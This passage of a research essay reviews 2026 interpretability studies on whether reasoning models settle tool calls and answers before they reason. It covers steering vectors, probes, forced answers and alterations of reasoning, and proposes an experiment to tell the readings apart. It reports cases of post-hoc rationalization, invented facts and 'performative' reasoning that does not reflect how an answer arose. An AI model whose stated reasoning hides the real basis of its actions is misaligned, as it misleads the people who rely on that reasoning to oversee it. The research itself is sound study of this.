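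The researchers describe this text as rationalization, meaning that the model justifies an action it has already chosen. But the vector was active while the model wrote the text. The vector might have made a call seem more appropriate, leading the model to reason badly and then make the call. In that case, the invented facts would be among the causes of the call.

Reasoning that contradicts the final answer is better evidence that the answer came from somewhere else. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* gives several examples from steered models that were not specially trained to reason. One model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. The reasoning can't have led to that answer. But the researchers were still adding the steering vector when the model wrote its answer, so they may have pushed the model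 towards "implausible" at that point. They acknowledge this and suggest that theteering should stop just before the answer.

### Steering at one moment

Other researchers have changed the activations only briefly. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of programming requests that differed in one verb. For example, Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in ordinary text when asked to "discuss" one. They averaged the difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt at layer 24 of the last prompt position, then added or subtracted the resulting vector only there.

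Adding the vector made the model call a tool for every held-out request that normally got a text reply, and subtracting it stopped every call. These perfect scores partly reflect the choice of examples, because the researchers kept only pairs in which the verb made a difference. But the vector also worked in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, where it induced calls in 70% of turns that would have been text and suppressed about 37% of calls. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5%.

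This is much better evidence that a state at the end of the prompt can determine a tool call. But the researchers had switched off Qwen3-8B's reasoning, so the call was the first thing the model could output, and the early leaning was the same state that directly produced the call. The experiment therefore can't show whether that state would have kept its influence through several hundred tokens of reasoning.

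It does support a structuring role for another part of the prompt. The instructions for formatting a tool call made the model very likely to call a tool whenever the user set it a task. The average probability of a call was 0.85 with a neutral request and 0.004 with a verb like "discuss". Gong and colleagues found that verbs like "discuss" activate features that counteract the tendency to call, while verbs like "write" mostly don't affect it. The formatting instructions set a default, and the verb determines whether the model departs from it. When the model appears to decide to call a tool, it may only be following that default.

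Brief steering can also affect a model's output after the steering stops. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 8B and school mathematics problems. Early steering made "Let" the most likely first word, as in "Let's work through this", and that word starts the model on a step-by-step solution. Once the word is in the text, it keeps influencing what follows without further steering.

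Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested brief steering more broadly, on four models and five tasks. They steered only the last prompt token, or a short stretch starting there. This often had much of the effect of steering throughout. In one kind of test, it still changed the format of the final answer after the model had finished reasoning. An early state can therefore influence a model's behavior much later. But reasoning about a problem gives a model little reason to change the format of its answer, whereas reasoning about whether to use a tool is likely to produce arguments for and against using it.

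Planned rhymes are another case in which an early state affects later output. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Claude plans a rhyming word before it completes the line. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a later proposal by Hanna and Ameisen that a state counts as a plan only if it influences both the later word and the words that lead up to it. This criterion excludes a by-product, which influences neither, but it doesn't distinguish a decision from a disposition, because a model can prepare for one ending and still switch to another.

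### Asking for the answer early

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, looked for early signs of a choice in the models' answers instead of their activations. They took a complete piece of reasoning and cut it off after each sentence. Each time, they added the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the opening of an answer, and let the model finish the answer. This method, which they call forced answer completion, shows whether and how the answer changes as the model uses more of its reasoning.

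Across four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's forced answers changed in 32% of queries on average, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens of reasoning after the last change. Both averages seem to leave out changes that lasted only a few sentences. Counting every change raises the first to about 37%. The results also varied greatly between tasks.

| Task for Qwen3-4B | Queries with any change | Queries with a lasting change |
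|---|---|---|
| Giving a numerical answer | 81% | 77% |
| Writing a search query | 47% | 37% |
| Answering a multiple-choice question | 41% | 33% |
| Choosing a tool | 2% | 1% |

A forced answer measures what the model would say if someone stopped it at that point. If a teacher collects an exam halfway through, a student who has written "42" will hand in "42", even if she was about to check her working and might have found a mistake. If she gets to finish and her answer is still "42", checking didn't change it, but she may have been willing to change it had she found a mistake. A stable forced answer could therefore mean that the model had already decided, or that it was only disposed to give that answer and nothing later changed it.

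The model may also work out the answer only when it is asked, because adding the opening of an answer makes it process new tokens, and it could solve an easy question while doing so. A forced answer of "B" after the first sentence therefore doesn't prove that the activations already encoded "B". The tool task, in which the model had to choose one tool from a list, may have been so easy that it never required reasoning. That task also didn't test the choice Esakkiraja and colleagues studied, which is whether to call a tool at all.

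Boppana and colleagues combined forced answers with probes. They also gave the reasoning so far to another language model and asked it whether the text already indicated a final answer. They ran these tests on the large models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, with general-knowledge questions from MMLU-Redux and much harder science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

On the general-knowledge questions, probes and forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before a model reading the text could identify the answer. The researchers call such reasoning performative, because the model continues as if it were still working out the answer. On the hard questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and of the model reading the text changed during the reasoning, where 0 means that they rose together. For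 DeepSeek-R1, this measure was 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, the difference between the two sets of questions was smaller, with values of 0.435 and 0.227.

The early state in the easy cases is probably more like a belief than a decision. DeepSeek-R1 may have recalled the meaning of a historical term as soon as it read the question, just as a person knows that Paris is the capital of France before explaining how she knows it, and without deciding that it is. Knowing a fact early can lead the model to decide early what to write, but a probe for the final answer doesn't distinguish the knowledge from the decision.

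### Does the later reasoning do anything?

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied problems where reasoning clearly helped, excluding those the model could solve without it. They tracked the model's confidence by forcing it to answer at different points in its reasoning, and found that confidence usually jumped after a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning for GPT-OSS 20B, but only 13% to 23% for Gemma 4 26B.

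For these problems, the answer seems to form during the reasoning, so the state at the boundary is a better candidate for a decision than anything at the end of the prompt. The researchers call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. In one test, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition mathematics problems and then forced the model to answer.

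| Numbers altered | Same answer after changes before the boundary | Same answer after changes past the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but calling the later text "epiphenomenal" is too strong. When the researchers altered half the numbers in the later text, 28% of answers changed even though the earlier reasoning was intact. The model was still using the later text, or at least could still be misled by it. Cutting that text off shows that the answer didn't need it, just as the fire in the burning house didn't need the match. The text could still influence the answer when it is there.

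In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) give another reason not to treat all reasoning as a performance. They also chose mathematics problems that models usually failed without reasoning, then removed as many steps as they could without losing the correct answer. On average, they had to keep between 18% and 31% of the steps leading up to the answer, so some of the reasoning was necessary even though much of it could be removed.

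### Reasoning that reverses an early answer

Boppana and colleagues report a clear reversal. They asked DeepSeek-R1 what a line of code would print in Python 3. At first the probe predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to about 90%. At step 38, the model considered a difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. This shouldn't have happened if the early state had been a decision in the sense of something that ends deliberation.

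Such corrections may be rare when a model is confident from the start. In 215 of 522 responses to the general-knowledge questions, the probe's confidence started at or above 90% and stayed there. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realizations were less than half as common per step in these responses as in the others. But the researchers selected these responses partly because confidence stayed high, so we can't infer from them how often a confident start leads to a reversal.

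*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tested early answers by replacing models' reasoning with an ellipsis, which changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. The researchers then had GPT-5 slightly edit each model's reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer. On questions about anachronisms, this changed 52% to 78% of answers, although probes could predict those models' answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began. A bad argument can therefore change an early answer that probes can read almost perfectly and that the model can give without reasoning. Early answers were firmer on questions about acceptable behaviour, where the edited reasoning changed only 10% to 38% of answers.

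Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, reports a possible late reversal in Qwen3-8B. The model was asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo used another language model, trained to answer questions about activations, to interpret those of Qwen3-8B. In five of six runs that ended with "drive", it read the activations just before the recommendation as "walk".

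Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning sometimes overrides it. With only six runs, this is very uncertain. The reading also comes from just before the model recommends driving, when most of the reasoning is over. If the method were detecting the model's decision, we would expect a reading of "drive" by then. It may instead have detected the more obvious option, whether or not the model was about to choose it.

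Kortukov and colleagues used a method that lets a model change course. Instead of forcing an answer after each sentence, they let the model continue freely ten times and counted the outcomes. This estimates

P(action | the reasoning so far),

which is closer to what we want to know about a decision than the answer a model gives when stopped. Starting from the prompt alone, between 23% and 88% of prompts led to more than one outcome, depending on the model and the behaviour. For those prompts, at least, nothing in the state at the end of the prompt had settled the action.

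The other prompts are harder to interpret. If a model does the same thing ten times out of ten, the action may already have been settled, or the same convincing reason may have come up in every run. Ten runs is also a small sample. In one example, a model's estimated chance of complying with a request was 70% after it began with "Okay" and 40% after "Alright", but with ten runs each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

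### Separating the four readings

In existing experiments, altering an early state at a single position can change a tool call when no reasoning follows, so early states are not always by-products. Reasoning can also reverse them, so they do not always settle the outcome. In a model that reasons before it acts, a particular early leaning could still be a decision, a disposition, a structuring state or a by-product.

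A better experiment would change the early state and the reasoning separately. Researchers would steer only at the last prompt position. In some runs, the model would then reason freely. In others, researchers would insert fixed reasoning for or against calling the tool, taken from the model's own runs on the same request. The readings predict different results for this experiment.

| Early state | If the model reasons freely | If the reasoning is fixed |
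|---|---|---|
| Decision | The action nearly always follows the push | The action still follows the push, even against the text |
| Disposition | The push makes one action more likely | The push has a smaller effect or none, and a strong argument outweighs it |
| Structuring state | The effect depends on which considerations come up | The same text has a different effect after a push |
| By-product | No change | No change |

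The runs with fixed reasoning are essential. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a push raises the share of runs whose reasoning favours a call from 20% to 60%, and that the model does what its reasoning favours 90% of the time. The rate of calls then rises from

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%

to

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%.

In this example, the early state affects the action only by influencing what the model writes, so the push would make no difference if the text were held fixed. But a researcher who looked only at runs where the model reasoned freely might conclude that the push had changed an early decision.

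To identify a structuring state, researchers would test whether the push and the argument interact. For example, a push on such a state might make the model respond more strongly to the argument that a fact may be out of date. A push that changes nothing at all supports the by-product reading only if it was strong enough, and in the right direction, to reveal an effect.
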